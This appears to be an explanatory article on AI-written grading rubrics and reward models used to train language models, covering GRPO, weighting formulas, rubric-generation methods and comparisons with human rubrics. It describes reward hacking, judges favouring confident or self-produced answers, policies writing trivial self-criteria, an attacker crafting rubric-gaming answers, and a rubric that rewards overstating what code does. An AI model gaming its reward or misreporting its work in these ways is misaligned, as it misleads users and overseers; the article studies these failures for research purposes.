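# AI-generated reward models and grading rubrics: agreement with human raters, human validation and self-grading

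## What rubrics, judges and reward models are

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. Rubrics come from schools, and AI developers now use them to train language models. Models write the criteria and check answers against them, and the resulting scores become rewards in further training. The model being trained is called the policy. A reward model is any model or program that turns an answer into a score for training. A judge is a language model prompted to grade answers (many papers say "verifier" or "grader"). People used to do most of the grading. AI can now do every step, but it is unclear when the resulting scores still measure quality as people would judge it.

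### Why training needs a score

A language model is first trained to continue text, which doesn't reward answers for being right or useful. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for better answers. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list it as the optimiser for eight of 19 methods, more than any other.

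GRPO grades on a curve. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes sampling 16 answers to each question and computing an "advantage" for each:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, comparable in size to the policy, to predict how well an answer will score. *CRAFT* (2026), a telecommunications paper, explains that GRPO drops that network and uses the group's scores as the baseline.

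Only score differences within the group affect training. If a judge scores every answer 0.1 too high, the error cancels out and does no harm, but if it adds 0.1 only to answers with a confident tone, the policy learns to sound confident.

For mathematics and code, a program can produce the score, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek required its policy to put final mathematics answers in a box so that a rule could compare them with the known solutions, and it used a compiler to run the policy's code against test cases. Trained with only these checks and an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, the policy improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models at this stage because it had seen policies exploit them.

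One question in the medical training set built for *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours. His blood is far too acidic, but correcting the imbalance too fast is dangerous, so the reference answer recommends about 150 units even though the usual formula gives 780. A program that looked for "780" would pass an answer that recommends the full amount, and looking for "150" instead would pass a lucky guess and fail a careful answer of 140. Essays are even harder to check this way, because there is no figure to look for and two good essays may have hardly a sentence in common.

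### Three kinds of score

The oldest substitute for an exact check is a scalar reward model fitted to human preferences. Raters pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and developers train a model to give each answer a single score, so that the scores predict those picks. In the common version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, raters should therefore prefer it about 73% of the time. The score comes without an explanation. Wolfe writes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that the method also needs many comparisons and that the model can rely on incidental features of the data, such as length or formatting.

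A scalar reward model described as trained on "human preferences" may reflect an AI's preferences instead. For the reward model that scored helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1*, an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the responses. It judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

A judge that gives one overall grade needs no fitting. Its prompt contains the question, the answer and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a grade on a scale such as 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. This method needs few resources and works on nearly any task. But the prompt doesn't define "good", so each grade depends on the judge's own interpretation. Wolfe also lists known biases towards the first of two answers, longer answers and the judge's own answers. The last bias, called self-preference, is a judge's tendency to grade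 its own or its model family's answers more favourably than their quality warrants.

A rubric reduces the judge's discretion. The judge marks each criterion separately, usually with a yes or a no, and a program adds up the marks. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish "analytic" rubrics, which rate dimensions such as clarity on a scale, from "atomic" ones, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. Atomic criteria are useful in practice because a person can check each mark, which isn't possible with a bare 7 out of 10. For example, if a judge marks "states the recommended dose" as met, a physician can read the same answer and see whether it does.

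The last two kinds of score overlap. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade, which worked somewhat better in their training runs than adding up separate item scores.

### The weighted rubric reward

Some criteria matter more than others, and some describe faults, so most rubrics carry weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give positive weights to things an answer should do and negative weights to things it should avoid. The score is then:

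reward = (weights of met positive criteria + absolute weights of avoided negative criteria) / (sum of all absolute weights)

Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and one fault, a false claim about a drug, with weight −4. The absolute weights sum to 14. An answer that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the fault earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11, so it scores 11/14, or 0.79. If the same answer contains the false claim, it loses those 4 points and scores 7/14, or 0.50.

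Other papers divide differently. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that summarise clinical evidence, subtracts penalties from the points earned, sets negative totals to zero, and divides by the positive points alone. *RubricArmor* (2026) ignores weights and takes the share of criteria met. Applied to the same rubric (with the fault reworded, for the equal-weight version, as a requirement to avoid it), the three formulas give:

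| Answer | Mahmoud and colleagues | *EvidenceAgentBench* | *RubricArmor* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets first and third criteria, avoids the fault | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Meets first and third criteria, commits the fault | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Blank page | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The blank page scores 0.29 under the first formula because it contains no false claim, so rubric scores can't be safely compared across papers without checking the formula. In GRPO training, the formulas in the first two columns would give the policy the same advantages, except where the floor at zero applies. Both are linear in points earned minus faults committed, and GRPO's rescaling within the group removes the remaining differences. Dropping the weights, however, changes what the policy learns.

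Choosing those weights is a judgement about values. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, an agent loses 6 points for one fabricated citation but gains only 5 for getting both the direction and the size of an effect right. The sign of a weight also has to match the wording of its criterion. One science rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' data gives a weight of −1 to the criterion that an answer "must not" make a certain mistake. If the formula above is applied literally, every answer that avoids the mistake loses a point. For their training runs, the team worded these criteria as mistakes the answer avoids and gave them a positive weight of 0.9.

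### Three jobs that AI can take over

Grading by rubric involves writing criteria, producing answers, and applying the criteria to those answers. The arrangement with the least self-reference has people write the criteria. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025. A model then applies the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also had a language model write the criteria, which makes theirs a generated rubric. At the other extreme, a single small model does all three jobs in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It breaks a task into subtasks, writes weighted criteria for each subtask before attempting it, does the work, and scores the result.

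| Arrangement | Writes the criteria | Applies them | Produces the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians | GPT-4-class judge | Model under test |
| Gunjal and colleagues, medical set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B |

Even the middle row is less independent than it looks, since OpenAI made both the writer and the judge.

When the same model writes both the rubric and the answer, the score doesn't reveal errors that the two share. If a model doesn't know that two drugs interact, its rubric will have no criterion for the interaction. A different judge might know about it, but a judge marking item by item has nowhere to record it. If the model that wrote the rubric also writes the answer, the answer will omit the warning and still get full marks. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a policy that writes its own criteria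 could write a few trivial ones and satisfy them all.

Lyu and colleagues compared self-grading with grading by a stronger model in a crafting game, where a program checks whether the agent made the target item. Before any training in rubric writing, the policy succeeded on 72.3% of tasks when it learned from criteria that it wrote and applied itself, 71.4% when a much stronger model, Kimi, wrote the criteria and the policy applied them, and 73.1% when Kimi did both. Those gaps are within the noise between runs. But in every run the program's check still supplied the reward for the overall task, so the experiment tested self-grading only on the intermediate steps. It doesn't show what happens to an essay-writing model with no such check.

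### Goodhart's law

Every score in this section is a proxy reward, a number that training maximises in place of the quality people want. Maximising a proxy tends to make it less reliable. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A judge's grades may track quality well among ordinary answers but badly among answers from a model trained for thousands of steps to score highly with that judge. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while quality stays flat or falls.

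Reward hacking differs from overfitting, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new ones. A policy that has hacked its reward gets higher scores even on new prompts, and the fault is in what the score measures. Testing it on new prompts with the same judge and rubric would therefore not expose the problem.

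The most common check on a judge is agreement, meaning how closely its verdicts match those of human raters on the same answers. The false-positive rate, which is the share of failing answers or unmet criteria that the judge passes, deserves separate attention because a policy can learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly passes. Researchers may also check the training judge against a reference panel of several strong judges from different model families, which never give reward. Mahmoud and colleagues use GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as their panel. When answers can be factually right or wrong, a held-out check can test correctness by a method that neither the policy nor the judge sees and that never enters the reward.

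Validity is whether a score measures the quality it is said to measure, which is different from all of these. A judge could agree with physicians on every item of a rubric that omits the drug interaction, and the score would still be wrong about the answer's quality.

### History

AI feedback entered training at scale with Constitutional AI (2022), in which Anthropic had a model critique and compare answers using a written list of principles. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in this kind of training, and puts the cost of one human preference at $1 to $10 or more and that of an AI preference at under a cent. In 2023 MT-Bench helped make judges that give a single overall grade a standard way to evaluate chat models. The same year Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured Goodhart's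 law directly. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxies. Constitutional AI had applied the same principles to every prompt, but in 2025 work such as *Rubrics as Rewards* moved to writing a rubric for each prompt and using its scores as rewards. By August 2026 Shan and Shao could cite rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though developers often document the practice only in part.

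## How a model writes grading criteria

Criteria written for a specific question separate good answers from bad ones better than a general list does. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared the two using criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench. Judges shown a physician's answer and a deliberately bad one picked the physician's more often when they had question-specific criteria. With broad criteria such as "accuracy", they often passed both answers, which produced ties. The test favors specific criteria because a model wrote the bad answers to suit other questions' rubrics. But Gunjal and colleagues found the same pattern in training, where using four generic criteria for every prompt produced a worse policy than using a separate rubric for each.

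Hiring physicians to write rubrics for 20,000 training prompts would be very expensive, so a model writes them. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library for this purpose, sorts the published methods into five types by how the model reasons. The information the model is given matters more than how it reasons when deciding whether to trust a rubric, because everything else in the rubric comes from the model itself.

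### The instruction alone

The cheapest methods show the model only the user's request. In TICK (2024), the model turns the request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. *RocketEval* (Wei et al., 2025) also reweights the questions to fit existing annotations. With the small Gemma-2-2B as judge, its scores correlated at 0.965 with human preferences, comparable to GPT-4o's, at less than a fiftieth of the cost. The annotations add information beyond the request, but they can only change how much each question counts, not add questions that the model left out.

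CheckEval starts from dimensions that people choose, such as coherence. It then breaks them into questions, adds variations and filters the result, according to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025). People therefore choose what the rubric covers, but they don't decide what counts as a pass.

In the earlier example of the man with severe acidosis, the usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) of sodium bicarbonate, far more than a safe first dose. A model that sees only the question might write criteria that require an answer to apply the formula, reach 780 mEq and state a dose for the first four hours. An answer that recommends the full 780 mEq would then get full marks, even though it could harm the patient. A model that knew more medicine would add that doctors first give only part of the total, a fact missing from the question.

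The quality of a rubric can depend heavily on which model writes it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several models write rubrics from the instruction alone. GPT-4.1-mini then applied all the rubrics to pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is objectively better. Rubrics by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite favoured the better answer 62% of the time, and those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash 83% (guessing would give 50%). This is probably because a model that can solve the problem can write the solution into the criteria.

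Refining the checklist prompt helped less. When Gemini wrote the checklists, average accuracy over nine test sets was 70.1% with a plain prompt, 71.0% with TICK and 73.0% with RocketEval. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that the best method varies with the judge and the task, and that grading sometimes improves when only some answers get a checklist.

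Dhole gives the model expert knowledge without giving it an answer. The method searches HealthBench for similar questions and shows the model the physicians' rubrics for 20 of them. For the bicarbonate question, a rubric from another acidosis case might include monitoring potassium, which is useful here too. It might also include giving insulin, which makes sense only if diabetes caused the acidosis.

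### A reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues give the model the question and a reference answer. Under their four principles, the criteria should be based on expert knowledge, cover many aspects of quality (including common errors), reflect how much each aspect matters, and make sense without the judge having to look anything up.

Their prompt requests 7 to 20 criteria, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. "Essential" facts get a weight of 5, "important" reasoning 3 or 4, and "optional" extras 1 or 2. Common mistakes, called "pitfalls", get −1 or −2. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini did the same for about 20,000 science prompts. The average rubric had 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

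When given the reference answer, GPT-4o wrote seven criteria for the bicarbonate question. One of the two essential criteria requires a clear recommendation of about 150 mEq over the first four hours. An answer that recommends the full amount now loses points.

But the rubric also copies incidental features of the reference. One criterion, with a weight of 3, requires the calculation to come before the adjusted dose because the reference uses that order. Read literally, it penalises a doctor who states the dose first and explains it afterwards. Neither the rubric nor the reference mentions repeat blood tests, which doctors use to decide how much more to give.

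Errors in the question can also end up in the rubric. One science prompt, on whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, includes a question about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is one sentence stating that ethanol is the better solvent. One of the rubric's seven criteria covers that fact, and another, with a weight of 4, requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. An answer that points out the mistake could lose credit on that criterion. The reference answer contributed very little to this rubric, so most of it came from the question and from o3-mini.

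Gunjal and colleagues use "explicit" aggregation to mean adding up separate marks for each criterion, and "implicit" aggregation to mean showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade. For explicit aggregation, they replaced the model's numerical weights with a fixed weight for each category, such as 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones.

Implicit aggregation improved scores over "direct Likert" grading, which gives a single grade without a rubric, by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may reflect biases in how it grades. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because its questions have known answers.

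A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric written with the reference | 35.9% |

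The reference alone or the rubric alone adds about 8 points, and the two together add 12. The choice of rubric writer had a smaller effect than in the JudgeBench test. Without references, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, and those from GPT-4o, the best of the six writers, led to 34.2%. Gunjal and colleagues also count answers by stronger models as references, and in that case the outside information is another model's opinion.

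Policies scored 37.2% both with and without pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model struggles to write useful pitfall criteria because doing so requires anticipating the mistakes a policy will make.

### A preferred and a rejected answer

One remedy, used in *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), is to show the model two answers and tell it which is better. The model then writes "hard rules", which restate the prompt's explicit requirements, and "principles", which describe more general qualities such as sound reasoning.

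Liu and colleagues then filter the rubrics. The same model reads each rubric and both answers, this time without the label, and predicts which answer is better. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the whole rubric.

This filter can't remove one bad criterion from a rubric that otherwise works, or distinguish a real reason for the preference from a coincidence. Suppose the preferred answer to the bicarbonate question recommends 150 mEq in a numbered list, and the rejected one recommends 780 mEq in a paragraph. "Uses a numbered list" then predicts the label as well as "recommends a partial dose". If neither answer mentions repeat blood tests, the comparison gives the model no basis for adding a criterion about them.

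The table compares criteria for this question. The middle column paraphrases the rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' data, and the other two are invented examples.

| | Instruction alone | With a reference answer | With a preferred and a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Reaches 780 mEq | Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Recommends only part of the 780 mEq |
| Reasoning | Applies the formula correctly | Explains that a partial dose avoids overcorrection | Distinguishes the total deficit from the first dose |
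| Presentation | States a dose for the first four hours | Shows the calculation before the adjusted dose | Uses a numbered list |

The label is the outside information here, and its source varies by prompt. For prompts with requirements that code can check, programs picked the preferred answer. For the medical prompts and some of the science prompts, two reward models ranked the answers, so the preferred answer is one that other AI systems scored highly. A rubric that passes the filter on those prompts agrees with the reward models and may have inherited their biases.

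Liu and colleagues used the data to train an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer and a judge of the same size. Together they averaged 68.5% accuracy on preference benchmarks, compared with 61.7% for the best existing judge of similar size. Policies trained with them improved by 2.9% on average. When Yang and colleagues paired the rubric writer with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, its rubrics reached 68.0%, below the 70.1% from prompting Gemini with the instruction. The rubric writer's small size may explain part of the gap.

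### Answers sampled during training

Developers who write a rubric before training can't anticipate every habit the policy will pick up. One known example is self-praise, where an answer claims that its advice is the most relevant and the judge accepts the claim. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria during training.

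At each step, the current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight answers to the same prompt. o3-mini compares the answers in pairs, looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and turns these into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. The judge uses these along with the original criteria to compute the reward.

Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The original rubric has one criterion, that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues describe as a desirable quality that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that remark would reward a false claim.

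o3-mini is prompted to base every new criterion on one of the answers and not to use its own knowledge. This keeps the criteria close to what the policy is doing, but it is also a general weakness of the method, because errors in the answers can become criteria and a fact that every answer omits can't enter the rubric.

The method also has a mathematical motivation. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum over all the relevant criteria and that the rubric contains only some of them. Let g_true be the direction in which training should move the policy's parameters and g_rubric the direction in which it does move them. Then:

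‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to an answer, and the square-root term measures how sensitive that probability is to the parameters. Each missing criterion that o3-mini finds lowers the limit on the error. However, the proof applies only if every criterion in the rubric belongs there. The claim about limewater does not belong in the rubric, and adding it could increase the error.

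Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8% over training with fixed, human-written rubrics alone. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) had less success with the method as a baseline in *EvoRubrics*. On the hard part of HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter policy earned 8.0% of the available points when trained with the method and 27.8% when trained with physicians' fixed rubrics. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored almost the same with either. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once and were testing a rival method, so these results mainly show that the gains may not carry over to new settings.

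Their own method trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. Both start from the same model. At each step the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equal parts:

- how far apart it spreads the answers' scores
- how much its criteria differ from one another
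- how closely it resembles the physicians' rubric
- how much the answers improve, by the physicians' rubric, after the policy revises them with the new one

The resulting 4-billion-parameter policy scored 36.6% on the hard HealthBench questions, up from 22.5% for the original model. Ding and colleagues also tried training without the physicians' rubrics, rewarding a rubric if revising answers to suit it raised their scores on that same rubric. This policy still reached 34.0% on HealthBench. On a second medical benchmark, the original model scored 56.0%, and preparatory training on another model's answers lowered that to 45.7%. Further training raised the score to 60.5% with the physicians' rubrics and lowered it to 41.7% without them.

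*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) also uses no human labels. A single 8-billion-parameter model alternates between 50 training steps on answering and 50 on writing rubrics. A rubric earns reward when it helps a small, fixed judge score the better of two answers higher. The pairs come from the model's own outputs, and Li and colleagues mainly assume that a recent answer is better than one from earlier in training. This assumption is risky because, if the model has learned to pad its answers, the recent ones have more padding and the model earns reward for writing criteria that favour padding.

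The policy averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and 67.5% when the untrained 8-billion-parameter model did. Most of these benchmarks have checkable answers, so the gain doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. But more than half of the gain over the untrained rubric writer came from one coding benchmark. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended benchmark, the policy scored 42.2%, compared with 45.5% and 45.9% for the two baselines.

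The rubrics also came to include more specific expected values. Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria containing them rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In one mathematics rubric, a single criterion with 80% of the weight came to state the expected answer. The small judge can apply such a criterion more easily because it only has to match a value, but when the rubric writer gets the problem wrong, correct answers lose most of their marks.

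Later methods vary the schedule. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) divides updates between the policy and the rubric writer according to how informative the rewards are. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds one criterion every 100 steps and gives the newest criterion half of the total weight. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the answers in pairs. In a human evaluation of creative writing, the trained policy beat the starting model 70.5% of the time.

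### Answers written to cheat the rubric

In RubricArmor (October 2026), Yang and colleagues look for a rubric's weaknesses before training begins. A model first writes a rubric from the instruction alone. An "attacker" then tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but substantially fails the task. For example, if the rubric for "What is the capital of France?" only requires the answer to name Paris, the attacker can satisfy it by writing that Paris is the capital of France and lies in Asia.

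An attack counts only if the training judge gives the flawed answer full marks and a second judge, which never sees the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A "repair" model then revises the rubric. The revision stands if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without a change.

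With Gemini as the writer, this raised average accuracy on the nine preference sets from 70.1% to 77.1%. The best competing method, which refines criteria by comparing several strong answers, reached 74.0%. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing out flawed answers, since accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible flaws. The rubrics barely grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench), so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

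Accuracy on preference benchmarks poorly predicts how well a reward works in training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a scalar reward model got 86.4% on one such benchmark but produced the worst policy. Yang and colleagues' training runs are therefore stronger evidence. They trained three policies on 2,000 real user requests, and RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures. With RubricArmor, the smallest policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length, rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best competing method reached 22.8%. GPT-4.1 graded these tests and GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model from the same family, gave the training rewards, so the two may share some preferences.

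The process uses no human or reference answer. The attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer are all the same model with different prompts, so they miss the same errors. If the model treats 780 mEq as a safe first dose, none of the four roles will flag it.

### Reward code and self-stated principles

Models wrote reward functions for robots before they wrote rubrics for training language models. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short description of a task, such as spinning a pen in a robotic hand. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions in code, and the team trained a policy with each. They used a separate measure of success to pick the best function. This outside measure was crucial because it exposed any function that a policy could satisfy without doing the task. GPT-4 then revised the best function using statistics from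 the training run. The final functions beat human experts' functions on 83% of 29 tasks. In *DrEureka*, a 2024 successor, the model also chose how to vary the simulated physics so that the policies would work on real robots.

Code has a smaller role in grading text. A model can write a program that counts words or checks that an answer contains a required phrase. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) combines the results of such programs with a judge's scores. A program gives the same result every time, but it can only check the requirements the model wrote into it.

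Another approach uses one model to write the rubric and judge the answers. In self-principled critique tuning, which DeepSeek introduced in 2025, a reward model reads the question and the candidate answers, writes principles for judging them, criticises each answer using those principles and then gives scores. During training it receives a reward when its scores match known preferences. Running it several times produces different principles, and adding up the scores makes the result more reliable. Liu and colleagues' trained pair works similarly, but one model writes the rubric and the other judges. Taking a majority vote over five judgments raised the pair's accuracy from 68.5% to 71.2%.

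In both systems, the outside information is the known preferences, which are used only during training. After training, the model can see the answers when it writes its criteria. If one answer to the bicarbonate question cites three studies, the model may decide that citations matter, but it may never consider them if no answer cites any.

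## Checking generated criteria against human ones

A rubric score can be wrong because the criteria are bad or because the judge misapplies them. To test the criteria alone, researchers have the same judge evaluate the same answers with a human-written rubric and a generated one. If the judge picks the answer people prefer more often when it uses the human-written rubric, the criteria account for the difference. Researchers can also compare the two rubrics directly, which shows what the model left out but not whether adding it would change any verdicts.

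### The same judge with different rubrics

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets in which people had marked the better answer. Each pair had to be hard in at least one of three ways: the prompt made several demands, some of them unstated; the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone; or an answer reached a plausible conclusion through faulty reasoning. Chat makes up 36.5% of the pairs, coding and science about 24% each, and instruction following and safety the rest.

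For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only the criteria on which the annotators agreed. Most rubrics ended up with four to six criteria.

Seven judges chose between the answers without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric. The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer people preferred (guessing would give 50%).

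| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. The choice of rubric also mattered more than the choice of judge. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge here, scored higher with human rubrics than Gemini-3-Pro did with its own. Two judges scored well below 50% without a rubric, which can happen because the worse answer often looks better.

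The gap was widest on safety. Gemini-3-Flash got 25.3% of the safety pairs right with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones. In one example, a user asks for explicit writing about a real celebrity. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the generated rubric requires the details the user asked for, so a refusal fails the generated one.

People were not much more accurate than Gemini when using generated rubrics. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, two experienced evaluators picked the preferred answer 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's accuracy as a judge fell from 83% to 54% on the same pairs. The evaluators could presumably see that some of the answers they chose were worse, but they had to follow the rubric.

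Extra computation didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash scored 58.0% without extra refinement, 58.6% after one extra round and 58.2% after two, but it scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt.

### Comparing the lists

To find out what the generated rubrics lacked, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the human ones, criterion by criterion, using two measures:

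recall = human criteria matched by at least one generated criterion / all human criteria

unmatched-criterion rate = generated criteria that match no human criterion / all generated criteria

Suppose a human rubric has five criteria and a generated one has eight. If three of the generated criteria match two of the human ones, recall is 2/5, or 40%, and the unmatched-criterion rate is 5/8, or 62.5%. Zhang and colleagues call the second measure the "hallucination rate", a misleading name because a criterion can be sound even if no annotator wrote it.

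A language model matched the generated criteria to human ones, counting two criteria as a match only if essentially the same answers would pass and fail both. For example, "is the explanation detailed?" doesn't match a criterion that requires one particular concept. On a sample of 200 generated criteria, human experts agreed with the model 79% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested four methods from the previous section, along with Auto-Rubric, which refines criteria and then condenses them:

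| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Unmatched-criterion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubrics (prompt only) | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

Even the best method missed nearly half of the human criteria, and in every case more than half of the generated criteria had no human counterpart. CheckEval may have had the highest recall because people choose the dimensions it starts from.

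Dhole compared generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. A small model rated each generated criterion's similarity to each physician's criterion from 0 to 9, and a physician's criterion counted as missed if its best match scored below a threshold. The scale gives partial credit for near matches, but the share of missed criteria depends on the threshold. Rubrics generated from the question alone shared little wording with the physicians' rubrics and were only moderately similar in meaning.

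A generated rubric can also contain criteria that are unnecessary or too rigid. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 574 human and 732 generated criteria from 1 to 5 for necessity and rigidity. It gave the lowest necessity score to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones, and the highest rigidity score to 12.8% of the generated criteria and 7.7% of the human ones. The averages were close, so most generated criteria were about as reasonable as human ones, but one bad criterion can reverse the result when two answers are nearly tied.

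### An honest answer that fails the rubric

One prompt in RubricBench asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with its own query language. The user wants the code "to handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. Here are the two rubrics in short form:

| Human rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|
| Admits that handling every case is unrealistic | Treats handling every case as a requirement |
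| States which queries the code supports and which it doesn't | Requires specific software libraries that the user didn't mention |
| Implements the supported part | Requires a specific design pattern |

Answer A is a partial converter presented as a complete one. Answer B explains that a complete converter isn't feasible and offers one for a limited set of queries. The human rubric scores B higher, but the generated rubric scores A higher because B is incomplete. A policy trained on the generated rubric would learn to overstate what its code does.

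The libraries and the design pattern may be sensible choices, but the rubric turns them into requirements. The more serious mistake is to accept the request as written. The same mistake occurs when a user asks what "120000 for 30 year" will yield in savings. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing interest rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks for the rate.

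The SQL example may be less clear-cut than it looks. Zhang and colleagues list the same request among cases in which a judge misapplied a human rubric. In that entry, B's conversion logic consists only of comments, and the judge wrongly chooses B. If both entries describe the same pair, B is honest about its limits but doesn't complete the task either.

### How far to trust the gap

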